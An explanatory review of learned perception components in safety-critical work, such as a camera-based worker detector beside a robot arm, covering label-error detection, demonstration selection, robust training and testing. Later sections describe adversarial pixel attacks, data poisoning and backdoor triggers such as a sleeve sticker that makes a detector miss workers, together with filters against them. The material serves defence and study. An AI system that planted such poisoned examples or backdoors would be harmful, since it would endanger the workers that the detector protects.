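# Data sanitisation, robust training and testing for learned algorithms in safety-critical human-machine work

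## How learned algorithms go wrong in safety-critical work

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can physically harm people, property or the environment, such as aircraft controls, ventilators, railway signals and factory robots. Engineers traditionally wrote rules for how such a machine should behave, then checked the finished product against them. Many newer systems also contain a learned component, whose behaviour comes from training data instead of written rules. It might find pedestrians for a car's emergency brake, mark suspicious areas on an X-ray or work out where the nearest worker is standing. A person, such as the driver, radiologist or machine operator, usually does part of the job.

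In engineering, reliability is the probability that a component does its job under stated conditions for a stated time or number of demands. Engineers can estimate it well for a valve or a relay, but it is harder to estimate for a learned component. One basic reason, according to the US National Academies' consensus study *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), is that a learned component has only its training examples in place of a written specification.

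Developers have three main remedies. Data sanitisation means finding and removing or correcting bad training examples before training, though in most IT departments the phrase means wiping disks so that nobody can recover their contents. Robust training is any change to the training procedure meant to limit the harm from bad data, disturbed inputs or changed conditions. Testing shows where the component still fails and roughly how often, but does not itself fix the failures.

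### A camera beside a robot arm

Robots within reach of people usually move slowly. An international technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, limits the force and pressure with which a robot arm may strike each part of the body. A factory with no way to locate its workers has to run the arm at a speed that would be acceptable in the worst collision. A laser scanner can trigger a slowdown when something enters a zone around the arm, but it cannot distinguish a person from a trolley or a hand from a head.

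Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*, tested a neural network (a learned model with very many adjustable values) and a depth camera, which records the distance to each point in the picture. A robot arm tightened three screws on an engine block while a worker did other jobs around it. They compared four ways of finding the worker: a box around the body, an outline of the body, the positions of the worker's joints, and a separate outline for each body part.

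The arm slows when the worker comes closer than a minimum separation distance, which ISO/TS 15066 builds up as a sum:

S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

S_h is how far the worker can walk before the system reacts, S_r is how far the arm travels while the system reads the arm's position, and S_s is the arm's stopping distance. C is how far a body part can get into the watched area before the sensor registers it, and Z_d and Z_r are the errors in locating the worker and the robot. Bricher and Müller left out S_s because their arm slows and does not stop. They also left out C because they judged that the error in depth already covers it.

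The slowdown has to begin when the worker is just under 1.5 metres away, and most of that distance allows for the worker's walking. The method that outlines each body part took up to 812 milliseconds to react, and a person moving at the assumed 1.6 metres per second covers 1.30 metres in that time. The error in depth adds 15 centimetres, and the arm adds under 2 centimetres.

| Method | Longest delay measured | Distance walked in that time | Error in depth | Mean cycle time |
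|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box around the body | 370 ms | 0.59 m | 0.40 m | 24.84 s |
| Outline of the body | 559 ms | 0.89 m | 0.33 m | 25.60 s |
| Joint positions | 305 ms | 0.49 m | 0.21 m | 22.81 s |
| Outline of each body part | 812 ms | 1.30 m | 0.15 m | 22.78 s |
| Laser scanner | – | – | – | 26.98 s |
| No sensor, arm always slow | – | – | – | 35.08 s |

Compared with the laser scanner, the body-part outlines and the joint positions each cut the cycle time by more than 15%, while the whole-body outline cut it by 5% and the box by 8%. The larger reductions are financially valuable on a production line, but they depend on the network telling limbs apart, which is harder than detecting a person.

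These figures measure how fast the methods work. Bricher and Müller tested one subject on one task, ran each method ten times, and did no formal statistical testing. They describe the set-up as a feasibility study, not a certified safety system. Their longest delays are the longest observed in five minutes of measurement, not a worst-case limit. The networks date from roughly 2014 to 2018, so newer ones would probably be faster and more accurate.

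The distance formula, as Bricher and Müller used it, also has no term for a worker whom the network misses entirely. It only allows for errors in the position of a worker who has been detected. They report that in certain poses their recognition method found nobody. When the joint and box methods lost parts of a half-hidden worker, the arm slowed down, which added a few seconds. If a system assumed the area was empty whenever it detected nobody, the arm would speed up instead.

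### What an accuracy figure leaves out

Developers train a detector like this on a training set, a large collection of pictures, each with a label, which is the answer somebody has recorded for it. For a person detector, the label might be a box drawn around each person. The training algorithm runs the pictures through the network and computes the loss, a number that measures how far the network's answers are from the labels. It then repeatedly adjusts the network's internal values to reduce the loss. Bricher and Müller's networks learned from two public collections of general photographs, Microsoft's COCO and PASCAL-Part, and not from pictures of their own workshop.

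A low loss on the training set does not guarantee good performance on new pictures. The National Academies committee explains that statistical guarantees for new inputs exist, but they rest on assumptions that do not hold in practice. Developers therefore hold back some labelled pictures as a test set and report the trained network's accuracy, which is the share of these pictures it gets right. The figure describes performance on pictures of the same kind as those in the collection.

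Safety engineers count how often a function fails dangerously. IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety functions, has four safety integrity levels, from SIL 1 (least demanding) to SIL 4. The National Academies committee gives traffic lights as a possible example of SIL 1 and an aircraft's electronic flight controls as an example of SIL 4. For a function that has to act only now and then, the standard counts dangerous failures per demand, meaning each occasion on which the function is needed, such as a worker walking up to a moving arm. SIL 1 allows between one failure in ten demands and one in a hundred, and SIL 4 allows between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000. For a function that works continuously, the standard counts dangerous failures per hour, and SIL 4 allows between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸.

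The best image classifier that the National Academies committee cites gets 97.0% of pictures right on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The committee compares this with the maximum error rate commonly allowed for a system with an algorithmic part, which is 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion. Taken literally, the classifier's error rate is thirty million times that limit, and the committee concluded that existing machine-learning methods alone cannot close this gap.

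The comparison is looser than it looks. The committee's footnote for the 97.0% leads to Tan and Le (2019), in *EfficientNet*, whose headline result is 84.3%. That is top-1 accuracy, where only the network's first guess counts. Tan and Le also list top-5 accuracy, which counts a picture as correct if the right label is anywhere among the first five guesses, and the 97.0% is probably one of those figures. A robot arm doesn't get five guesses. Elsewhere in the same study the committee makes the comparison with a 5% error rate, so the exact number was evidently never the point. (It was also six years old by the time of publication.)

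The bigger problem is that the two figures may not share a unit. The 97.0% is a share of pictures, while the committee gives no unit for the one in a billion; in IEC 61508 a figure of that size would be per hour. One misread picture does not necessarily cause an accident, and how many it takes depends on how the errors are distributed.

Two detectors for the robot arm can each find the worker in 97% of the pictures that contain one, yet fail dangerously at very different rates. Suppose each takes five pictures a second and has two seconds to notice an approaching worker, so that it fails dangerously only if it misses ten pictures in a row. If the first detector's misses are independent, the chance of ten in a row is 0.03¹⁰, or about 6 in 10¹⁶, which is far better than any standard requires. If the second detector misses every picture of a crouching worker and no others, and 3% of approaches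 are by crouching workers, it fails in 3% of approaches. At six approaches an hour, that is a failure about every five and a half hours.

Real detectors are probably nearer the worse end of the range, because consecutive pictures of the same person in the same pose are almost identical. A failed slowdown still does not necessarily injure anyone. The worker may step back, and in Bricher and Müller's collision measurements the controller stopped the arm once the external force on a joint passed a set limit. Three failures in a hundred demands would fall within the numerical band for SIL 1, but the standard also requires evidence about how engineers designed and built the function, which is hard to provide for a trained network.

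So the ratio of thirty million is not a measurement. I still expect the committee's conclusion to hold, because the argument for it does not depend on that ratio. An average over pictures hides the rare conditions in which a detector fails every time, and a failure rate near one in a billion would take impractically long to demonstrate by testing. Based on the state of knowledge at the end of 2024, the committee looks for a solution in the design of the whole system, with additional sensors, fault detection and independent safety functions around the network.

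### Where the errors come in

Unreliability enters a learned component at three places: the training data, the training procedure and the conditions of use.

| Where | Example beside the robot arm | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | A labeller overlooks a crouching worker, so the picture counts as empty | Data sanitisation |
| Training procedure | The loss charges the same for missing a worker at five metres as at half a metre | Robust training |
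| Conditions of use | New overalls, low sun through a skylight, dust on the lens | Robust training for changes that developers foresee; testing to find the others |

Bad training data can be an accident or an attack. A label error is a recorded answer that is wrong by accident. In data poisoning, an attacker plants examples to change what the model learns. The nastiest form is the backdoor, behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, such as a particular sticker on a sleeve. Sanitisation addresses all of these, but it can only work on the examples that are there, so a perfectly clean training set may still contain no crouching workers. The National Academies committee points out that many projects train on data collected for another purpose, which makes it hard to say what the data cover.

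Conditions of use can cause failures through distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. Engineers try to limit this by defining an operating domain, the conditions for which they design and approve the system, but real conditions sometimes fall outside it. In the National Academies' *Making Machine Learning Safer in High Stakes Settings*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich says that learned systems tend to fail when they encounter something new, and that organisations need a standing process for detecting novelties, collecting data on them, and then retraining and rechecking the system. A held-out test does little to reveal these failures because its data come from the same collection as the training set and have the same gaps.

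Wen (2023), in *The Digital Divide in Process Safety*, drew up a similar list for chemical plants and other process industries. It includes imperfect sensor data, vulnerable algorithms and poor adaptation to a changing environment. It also includes factors that no change to the algorithm would affect, such as the division of work between operator and machine and the wide variety of things people do.

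### When the person and the machine disagree

Wen (2023), in *Alert of the Second Decision-maker*, defines human-AI conflict as a difference between the human operator and the AI in observation, interpretation or action. With the robot arm, an observation conflict would occur if the camera measured a gap of 2.0 metres when the worker could see it was 1.2. In an interpretation conflict, both detect the same shape, but the network wrongly labels it a trolley. In an action conflict, the arm speeds up while the worker reaches in. One kind can lead to the next, but an interpretation conflict can also arise when the observations agree, and an action conflict can arise on its own.

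Wen counts any automated system with a sensor, a controller and an actuator as "AI". One of his main examples, the Boeing 737 Max, involved no machine learning. A faulty sensor reading set off flight-control software that pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to pull up. His other example, cars that brake for obstacles that are not there, is closer to the robot arm.

For observation, Wen measures the conflict by subtraction. Write x_A for the machine's reading and x_H for the human's. Each equals the normal value plus whatever has gone wrong: a sensor fault f_S or cyberattack f_C on the machine's side, a human error f_H or sabotage f_I on the other. The normal value cancels, which leaves

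x_A − x_H = f_S + f_C − f_H − f_I

In the example above, the sensor fault and the conflict are both 0.8 metres. If the worker glances at a display, believes it, and also takes the gap to be 2.0 metres, the human error is 0.8 metres too. The conflict is then zero, although the danger remains. The formula measures only disagreement, so it misses over-reliance, which is accepting an algorithm's output when the person should have checked or rejected it.

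Wen proposes remedies other than data sanitisation, robust training and testing. One is conflict-tolerant control, arguing that a robust controller can offset a small fault or attack but not a large one. (Robust control, unlike robust training, concerns how a controller copes with disturbances in the system it controls.) He also suggests that a human outside the human-AI pair could settle disputes promptly, and he calls for more security research, naming polluted data, adversarial samples and backdoors as threats. An adjudicator might suit a chemical plant where pressure builds over minutes, but would be too slow to help beside a robot arm that a worker can reach in under a second.

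*The Digital Divide in Process Safety* by Wen argues that there is more room to improve people's reliability than the machine's. His case study of a gas-liquid separator shows how much the estimated accident probability depends on the assumptions. Multiplying the failure probabilities of four protective layers, two of them human, gave 10⁻⁷. A more detailed model, with dependencies between causes and different input figures, gave between 7.6 × 10⁻⁶ and 1.1 × 10⁻⁴. Some of those inputs are expert judgement, and Wen did not examine learned controllers, so the estimates do not apply to a system with a camera and a neural network.

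Researchers have seldom studied disturbed inputs and the human partner together. *Position* (2025), a paper on human factors in adversarial analysis, counted 9,275 papers on adversarial AI from 2021 to 2025 and found 9 that dealt meaningfully with the human side. Wen and AbouRizk attempted to study both in a 2024 simulation, *Interpretation Conflict in Helmet Recognition under Adversarial Attack*, which concerns software that checks whether construction workers are wearing safety helmets.

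Wen and AbouRizk took SqueezeNet, a small network that already recognised many kinds of object, and trained it further on 200 pictures of safety helmets from the Internet. They then slightly altered the pixels of another helmet picture, using a calculation on the network to find changes that would mislead it. They gradually strengthened the disturbance until the network's answer changed from "helmet" to "pencil sharpener". Stronger disturbances produced "wool", "mitten" and "dishrag". A human supervisor would still see a helmet, so the change of label is an interpretation conflict.

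Wen and AbouRizk measured the conflict between the network and the human by cross-entropy, which here equals −ln p, where p is the probability that the network assigns to the human's answer. At p = 0.9 the conflict is about 0.1, and at p = 0.1 it is 2.3. They report that the conflict grew with the strength of the disturbance. This is nearly true by construction, because the method alters the picture to raise the network's loss, and cross-entropy is the usual loss for this kind of network.

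The simulation shows that such a failure can happen, but it gives no failure rate. It used one test picture, one small network and no pictures from real building sites, limits that Wen and AbouRizk largely acknowledge. They also warn that logos, stickers, graffiti, dirt and shadow can have the same effect. They may be right, but they did not test this, and dirt does not fall on pixels selected to exploit the network's weaknesses. Their introduction includes a remark that is more informative about everyday use, though it gives no figures. When they tried to reproduce published helmet detectors with reported accuracies above 90%, using public pictures of construction sites, the results were unsatisfactory.

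Their proposals are much closer to robust training and testing than Wen's from the year before. They recommend adversarial training, which means training the model on inputs altered, within a set limit, to make it err as badly as possible. They also recommend evaluating the model's robustness and detecting disturbed pictures before the network classifies them. Finally, they want building sites to be clean and well lit, with equipment in good repair, which would make the sites look more like the training pictures without changing the algorithm.

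## Finding honest errors in training data

Anyone who draws boxes around workers in 100,000 pictures will get some of them wrong. A labeller may overlook a person behind an engine block, draw a box much too wide, or mistake a coat on a hook for a person. Sensors also introduce errors. For example, a depth camera may read 0.8 metres too far after somebody knocks it. Robots that learn by copying people also copy their clumsy movements. These errors are all accidental. Detecting deliberate data poisoning needs other methods, because the attacker tries to make the planted examples look normal.

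Checking every example by hand could take thousands of hours. Most tools therefore rank examples by how suspicious they look, and developers either check the highest-ranked ones or delete them without checking them.

### Random and systematic errors

Label errors are random when every picture of a worker is equally likely to be mislabelled. They are systematic when they follow a pattern, for example when labellers keep overlooking crouching workers.

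Systematic errors do more harm than random ones because the network learns the pattern. With enough data, a network trained with cross-entropy gives each label a probability that roughly matches how often the label occurs on similar pictures. If labellers overlook 10% of workers at random, the network learns to answer "worker" with a probability of about 0.9, whatever the pose, and still makes the right decision.

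Now suppose the labellers overlook 60% of crouching workers and nobody else, and 3% of the worker pictures show someone crouching. Then 1.8% of the worker pictures have a wrong label, less than a fifth as many as before. But when a worker is crouching, the network learns a probability of only about 0.4 that anyone is there, so it reports an empty area. This is the detector from the earlier example that failed about every five and a half hours. More data from the same labellers would not help, because they would still overlook 60% of crouching workers. If they also labelled the test set, most of these failures would count as correct answers.

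### Confident learning

*Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) describes a method that needs only the given labels and a trained classifier's probabilities.

The developer first gets predictions for pictures the network has not trained on, since a network can memorise a wrong label. They divide the data into, say, four parts, train on three, predict the fourth, and repeat this until every picture has a prediction.

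The second step sets a threshold for each class. For class j, it is the average probability that the network gives to j among the n_j pictures labelled j:

t_j = (1/n_j) Σ p_j(x)

If the network is overconfident about one class, that class gets a higher threshold.

The third step counts the pictures by given label and likely label. The likely label is the class whose probability reaches its threshold, or the most probable one if several do. Suppose the thresholds are 0.80 for "worker" and 0.90 for "empty". A picture labelled "empty" with a worker probability of 0.93 is a suspected error. A picture labelled "worker" with a probability of 0.70 for "empty" stays out of the count, although a rule that always took the likeliest class would flag it. For 1,000 invented pictures, the counts might look like this:

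| Given label | Likely "worker" | Likely "empty" | Not counted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "worker" | 285 | 15 | 100 | 400 |
| "empty" | 40 | 460 | 100 | 600 |

Scaling each row up to its total turns the 15 into 20 and the 40 into 48, so about 68 of the 1,000 labels are probably wrong. By this estimate, the labellers missed 48 of 428 workers (11%) but marked a worker in only 20 of 572 empty pictures (3.5%).

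In the last step, the developer removes the suspected errors or has someone relabel them. Northcutt and colleagues removed them and gave the remaining pictures slightly more weight to make up for those removed. Here the weighting factor for workers would be 428/380, or about 1.13.

They also proved that the method finds all the wrong labels and no others under certain conditions, one of which is that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class, not on the particular picture. This condition fails for the crouching worker, whom labellers miss because of the pose. Making "crouching worker" a separate class would help, but somebody would then have to label the poses.

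*Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) found that the errors confident learning flagged in CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, did not match the ones people recognised.

### Errors in test sets

Label errors in a test set can make a worse model score highest. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used confident learning to flag likely label errors in ten common test sets, six of images, three of text and one of audio. They showed flagged examples to five crowd workers each and counted an example as an error if fewer than three agreed with the given label.

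On average, the crowd workers confirmed 51% of the flags, and at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong. The error rate ranged from 0.15% in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to about 10% in QuickDraw, a set of sketches, and was 5.8% in ImageNet. Most of the errors were systematic.

These are lower bounds, because the crowd workers saw only flagged examples. Experts then reviewed 1,934 ImageNet pictures, including 1,000 that the method had not flagged, and judged 16% of the unflagged ones to be mislabelled. That would put ImageNet's total error rate near 20%. However, in more than half of those unflagged cases, both the given label and the suggested alternative were right. This problem comes more from allowing only one label per picture than from careless labelling.

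Correcting the labels hardly changed the ranking of 34 ImageNet models on the whole test set, but it nearly reversed the ranking on the 1,428 pictures where the crowd workers had agreed on a different label. On those pictures, NASNet, a large network, fell from first to 29th, while the small ResNet-18 rose from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that larger networks learn the labellers' systematic mistakes more closely.

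That is plausible, but the choice of pictures may have contributed. They found the errors with a ResNet-50, and these 1,428 pictures are the ones where people accepted its suggestion, so similar networks may have had an advantage. All of these models are also several generations old.

### Missing and misplaced boxes

The boxes used to train a person detector can be wrong in more ways than class labels can. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) re-annotated four widely used image datasets: COCO, on which Bricher and Müller's networks were trained; KITTI and Cityscapes, which show street scenes; and Pascal VOC, which shows everyday objects. Several people in turn marked every object they could find, others drew the boxes, and at least 11 people then judged what each box contained.

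| Collection | Boxes before | Boxes after | Clear cases missing | Clear cases misplaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO (validation part) | 36,781 | 51,487 | 2,685 | 3,497 |
| KITTI | 39,597 | 63,348 | 961 | 2,174 |
| Cityscapes | 62,649 | 65,856 | 2,229 | 1,318 |
| Pascal VOC | 31,561 | 34,262 | 761 | 1,290 |

Penquitt and colleagues call missing boxes the main source of error, which holds when every small and distant object is counted. Among objects at least 40 pixels tall on which the annotators largely agreed (the last two columns), misplaced boxes outnumber missing ones in three of the four collections. These objects are more relevant beside a robot arm, because a worker within 1.5 metres of the arm is large in the picture. Training on misplaced boxes could also make the detector misjudge the worker's position, which is one of the errors in the separation distance.

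The new labels changed the detectors' scores more than their ranking. The score is average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and combines how many objects a detector finds with how many of its boxes are right. On COCO, Grounding DINO's score fell from 56.9 to 52.1, but it still ranked first of six detectors.

KITTI was the exception. Three detectors trained on its original labels fell from between 65 and 79 points to about 27, while Grounding DINO, which had not trained on them, rose from 29.2 to 39.4 and moved from fourth place to first. KITTI's original annotators had deliberately left some regions unlabelled, and the trained detectors had probably learned to ignore the objects there. A detector would learn to miss the crouching worker in the same way, although many of KITTI's omissions followed a rule and were not mistakes.

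Recordings give an error finder more to work with than single pictures, because real objects persist from one moment to the next. Kang, Arechiga and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions*, used this on driving data from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. Their system learns from existing labels how common each box volume and speed is for each kind of object. It then runs a trained detector over the recording, links the detector's boxes into tracks, and drops every track that a human has labelled. The remaining tracks get a score, the average logarithm of those probabilities. A truck seen twice, with probabilities of 0.37 and 0.39 for its volumes and 0.21 for its speed, scores

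(ln 0.37 + ln 0.39 + ln 0.21) / 3 = −1.17

Tracks with higher scores look more like real objects that the labellers missed, so an auditor checks those first.

Kang and colleagues exhaustively checked one 15-second scene and found that labellers had missed 24 objects, 18 of which were among the system's top ten suspected errors for each class. The system also found a motorcycle that an internal audit had missed because it was visible for less than a second. In a public dataset from the ride-hailing company Lyft, 32 of 46 scenes contained errors. The score favours typical shapes, which is a weakness for the robot arm because a missed worker who is crouching would probably rank lower than one who is standing.

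A similar check might catch some sensor faults, such as a depth reading that jumps by half a metre between two frames, though Kang and colleagues did not test this. It would not catch the knocked camera that always reads 0.8 metres too far, because those readings are consistent with one another. Detecting that error requires comparing them with measurements from a second sensor or a tape measure.

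In 2026 Penquitt and colleagues compared three specialised methods for finding label errors in single images with a simple baseline. The baseline lists the boxes a detector draws that match no label, starting with the most confident. It did best on all four datasets. At its best setting, 57% of its flags on KITTI were real errors, and it found 62% of the errors. On COCO the figures were 38% and 51%. The specialised methods had looked better in earlier tests, which mostly used errors that researchers had inserted.

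All of these tools depend on a detector to propose the missing boxes, so they will not flag a worker whom both the labeller and the detector overlook. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of pedestrians in 1,497 KITTI pictures, found that the tools missed up to 66% of the errors, mainly because the detectors had never proposed a box at those locations.

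### A filter that deletes rare cases

Correctly labelled but unusual pictures often look like errors. The pictures that confident learning wrongly flagged in the 2021 audit included an aeroplane seen from inside its cockpit. The harm from such mistakes depends on what developers do with the flagged pictures.

Suppose a factory has 100,000 frames from a camera beside a robot arm. Of these, 2,000 are mislabelled and 1,000 are correctly labelled but show something rare, such as a crouching worker. A filter flags 80% of the mislabelled frames, 40% of the rare ones and 1% of the rest.

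| Frames | Before | Flagged | Left if deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled | 2,000 | 1,600 | 400 |
| Correct but rare | 1,000 | 400 | 600 |
| Other correct frames | 97,000 | 970 | 96,030 |
| Total | 100,000 | 2,970 | 97,030 |

About 54% of the 2,970 flagged frames are mislabelled, a higher share than for the baseline on COCO. Deleting all the flagged frames cuts the share of wrong labels from 2.0% to 0.4%, but also cuts the share of rare frames from 1.0% to about 0.6%. The detector would probably become more accurate on average but worse at finding crouching workers.

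If people review the flagged frames and make no mistakes, 400 wrong labels remain, as with deletion, but all 1,000 rare frames stay in the set. If a tenth of the 1,600 real errors are crouching workers whom the labeller overlooked, correcting the labels also gives the network 160 more examples of this rare case, whereas deletion would remove those frames.

Reviewers do make mistakes, though. Let e be the share of flagged frames that they judge wrongly. They correct 1,600 × (1 − e) labels and spoil 1,370 × e good ones, so the net number of errors removed is

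1,600 − 2,970e = 2,970 × (0.54 − e)

At a reviewer error rate of e = 10%, the review removes a net 1,303 errors and leaves 697. It adds as many errors as it removes when e equals the share of flags that are real errors, here 54%. If only one in ten of a filter's flags is a real error, reviewers who are wrong more than 10% of the time make the labels worse.

In the quickest check of the KITTI pedestrian labels, 11 people looked at each box and said whether they saw a pedestrian. This took a total of 38 seconds of human time per box and introduced several hundred errors. Penquitt and colleagues concluded that low-quality relabelling adds more errors than it removes. In a more careful check, people said separately whether the object was a real human and what the person was doing, then gave extra answers for disputed boxes. This took 78 seconds per box and introduced far fewer errors.

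At those rates, and with one box per frame, reviewing the 2,970 flagged frames would take about 31 hours with the quick check or 64 hours with the careful one. The careful check on all 100,000 frames would take about 2,160 hours. The factory should therefore use the careful check on the flagged frames, and perhaps on a random sample of the others to estimate how many errors the filter misses.

People tend to accept whatever label they are shown. Penquitt and colleagues (2026) re-annotated kitchen objects in COCO and found that the average probability of a label was 16.8 percentage points higher when annotators saw it as a suggestion, though they found no such effect on KITTI. It is therefore safer not to tell reviewers which frames the filter suspects, or why.

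Some pictures also have no agreed answer. The experts in the 2021 ImageNet review spent 67 seconds on each label, 13 times as long as the crowd workers, and still agreed at first on only 77% of the pictures. The 2026 re-annotation records such disagreement as a soft label, which gives the share of annotators who chose each class. This represents the disagreement more accurately than a forced majority label, but a robot controller must still decide whether to slow down for a shape that six out of eleven people identified as a colleague.

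### Choosing demonstrations for robots that imitate

When a robot learns by imitation, a person steers its arm through the task many times, and a network learns which movement the person made in each situation. These demonstrations have no labels to correct. A demonstration can also succeed and still teach the robot a bad habit, so developers need another way to decide which ones to keep.

Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, used influence functions, which estimate how a trained network would change if one training example counted slightly more, without training it again. They trained a network on all the demonstrations and let the robot attempt the task m times, recording R = +1 for a success and −1 for a failure. For each demonstration d and attempt i, they then estimated I(d, i), how much extra weight on d would raise the probability of the movements in that attempt. Apart from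 an adjustment for the length of the attempt, the score is

score(d) = (1/m) Σ R_i × I(d, i)

A demonstration scores high if it made the movements in successful attempts more likely, and low if it made the movements in failed attempts more likely. The developer removes the lowest-scoring demonstrations and trains again.

In one of their experiments, a real robot arm had to put a recycling bin under a shelf-like receptacle. Two thirds of the demonstrations showed the bin being slid into place, and one third showed it being picked up and moved. The researchers then changed the bin's weight distribution, which made sliding unreliable. A network trained on all the demonstrations always slid the bin and always failed. When the network was trained on demonstrations selected by the score above, the robot succeeded in 84% to 88% of attempts. An existing filter that favours consistent, predictable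 demonstrations performed badly. Picking up the bin varied more from one demonstration to the next, so the filter gave those demonstrations low scores and the robot still slid the bin.

This is the same problem as the deleted crouching worker, measured on a real robot. The evidence is thin, since each success rate comes from 25 attempts. The method also could not trace the failures to the sliding demonstrations until the robot had failed with the altered bin. For a robot working beside a person, somebody would have to stage such failures safely.

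The benefit of selection also depends on the task. Agia and colleagues found in simulation that about 15% of the demonstrations were enough to train a robot to lift an object, but that on another task, removing almost any demonstration made the robot perform worse. A developer therefore cannot assume that a smaller, cleaner set is better.

*Quality over Quantity* (Lee, Min and colleagues, 2026) scores demonstrations by their effect on a small reference set of good ones, without needing new attempts by the robot. In a simulated task with 100 successful and 100 failed recordings of an arm trying to put a can into a bin, ten successful recordings served as the reference. Across the paper's experiments, robots trained on the selected data beat those trained with two similarity-based selection methods by up to 23.2% in simulation and 30.0% on real arms. When Lee and colleagues selected single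 moments instead of whole recordings, they got too much grasping and lost much of the reaching. Separating successes from outright failures is an easy version of the problem because anyone can see whether the can is in the bin. A sound but unusual strategy that appears in none of the ten reference recordings would probably score badly.

Selecting or correcting existing data cannot add examples of crouching workers if none were recorded. Khan, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Safety-Driven Approaches in Human–Robot Collaborative Systems*, describe generative models, which produce artificial data, as a way to create training examples of rare or hazardous situations, but warn that they can carry biases of their own. For a movement as ordinary as crouching, it would be simpler to switch off the arm and record a few workers doing it.

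## Screening training data for planted examples

How an attacker can corrupt the training data depends on their access. Someone who posts pictures on a website from which developers collect data can add examples but cannot change other people's. A labelling contractor can also change labels. A company that trains the network for the factory controls the data, the training procedure and the finished network. Researchers usually assume that the attacker controls a small share of the data and knows how the defender trains and filters, because a defence that works only while its details stay secret is weak.

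Some attackers poison data to lower a model's accuracy overall. The detector beside the robot arm would then miss workers in many poses, and an ordinary test with correct labels would reveal the problem. A backdoor might instead make the detector miss only workers with a certain sticker on their sleeve. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman, 2022) also describes triggerless poisoning, which makes the model misclassify one particular picture without any change to it.

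### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

Normally, no picture in the test set contains the trigger. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) added 250 mislabelled pictures, each with a small mark as the trigger, to CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training pictures per class. The network got 92% to 93% of ordinary test pictures right, the same as a network trained on clean data, but it put about 90% of marked pictures in the class the attacker had chosen.

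Even if a few triggers end up in the test set by chance, nobody is likely to notice. If two pictures in a factory's 10,000-picture test set show the sticker and the detector misses both, its measured accuracy falls by 0.02 percentage points. That is much less than the 0.17 points or so by which the measured accuracy of a 97% accurate detector typically varies between random test sets of that size.

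Testers could look for the trigger by putting stickers on sleeves, but 20 colours, 10 shapes and 50 positions already make 10,000 combinations, and the trigger might not be a sticker.

### What each filter assumes

Most filters are based on the assumption that an attacker has to make planted examples different from clean ones, because examples that closely resemble clean ones would hardly change what the model learns. The developer can therefore remove whatever looks too different. Filters vary in how they measure the difference.

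| Filter | Removes examples that | Works if planted examples |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the class centre | lie far from the average of all examples with the same label | lie far from that average |
| Nearest neighbours | lie far from even their closest few neighbours | are isolated |
| Training loss | fit badly with a model trained on all the data | contradict the other examples |
| Singular-value decomposition | depart from the few patterns that account for most of the variation in the data | do not follow those patterns |
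| Spectral signatures | stand out within their class in the network's internal calculations | form a distinct group there |
| Rejection on a trusted test | lower accuracy on a set of examples that the developer trusts | visibly reduce accuracy |

Nelson and colleagues proposed rejection on a trusted test for spam filters in 2008. The developer trains one model with a given training example and one without it, compares them on a trusted set, and rejects the example if it makes the result worse. A backdoor gets past this check if its examples leave ordinary accuracy unchanged. The check can also miss other harmful examples, because one example out of hundreds rarely makes a measurable difference.

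To use spectral signatures, which Tran and colleagues introduced, the developer first trains a network on all the data. For each picture in a class, they take the representation r, the list of numbers that one of the network's last layers computes, and subtract the class average r̄. Singular-value decomposition gives the direction v along which these differences vary most. Each picture then gets the score

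score = ((r − r̄) · v)²

The developer removes the highest-scoring pictures from every class and trains again. The number removed is 1.5 times the largest number of planted pictures the developer expects.

The method works because the network has learned to assign the class from the mark alone, so its later layers amplify the mark. The same calculation failed on the raw pixels. Tran and colleagues removed most, and often all, of the planted pictures. After retraining, the network misclassified marked pictures about as rarely as a network trained on clean data.

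They also proved a condition under which the method separates the two groups almost completely. Let ε be the share of planted pictures in the class, d the distance between the averages of the planted and clean pictures, and σ an upper limit on how widely either group spreads in any direction. It is enough that

d² ≥ 6σ² / ε

At ε = 5%, d must be at least 11 times σ, and at ε = 0.1%, at least 77 times σ, so the condition is harder to meet when the attacker plants fewer examples.

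Filtering also removes clean data. A factory that allows for 5% planted frames would delete 7.5% of its frames, or 7,500 out of 100,000. If an attacker had planted only 250, at least 7,250 of the deleted frames would be clean, and frames of crouching workers would probably be over-represented among them.

### How much damage can survive a filter

Testing a filter against known attacks cannot show that it will stop a new one. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) therefore calculates an approximate upper limit on the damage from any attack that adds a given share of examples to the training data.

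Suppose the attacker adds ε planted examples for every clean one, and the filter lets through only examples inside a permitted region. Pick any reference model. Training chooses the model with the lowest total loss on the clean and planted examples together, so the trained model's total cannot exceed the reference model's. Because loss is never negative, the trained model's loss on the clean examples alone cannot exceed that total either. This gives

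trained model's clean loss ≤ reference model's clean loss + ε × L_max

where both clean losses are averages and L_max is the reference model's largest loss on any permitted example. The developer looks for the reference model that makes the right-hand side smallest.

With a clean loss of 0.05, 3% planted examples and an L_max of 4, the limit is 0.05 + 0.03 × 4 = 0.17. Steinhardt and colleagues used a loss that is at least 1 for every wrong answer, so at most about 17% of answers can be wrong. If a looser filter allows an L_max of 20, the limit rises to 0.65, which is too high to be of much use.

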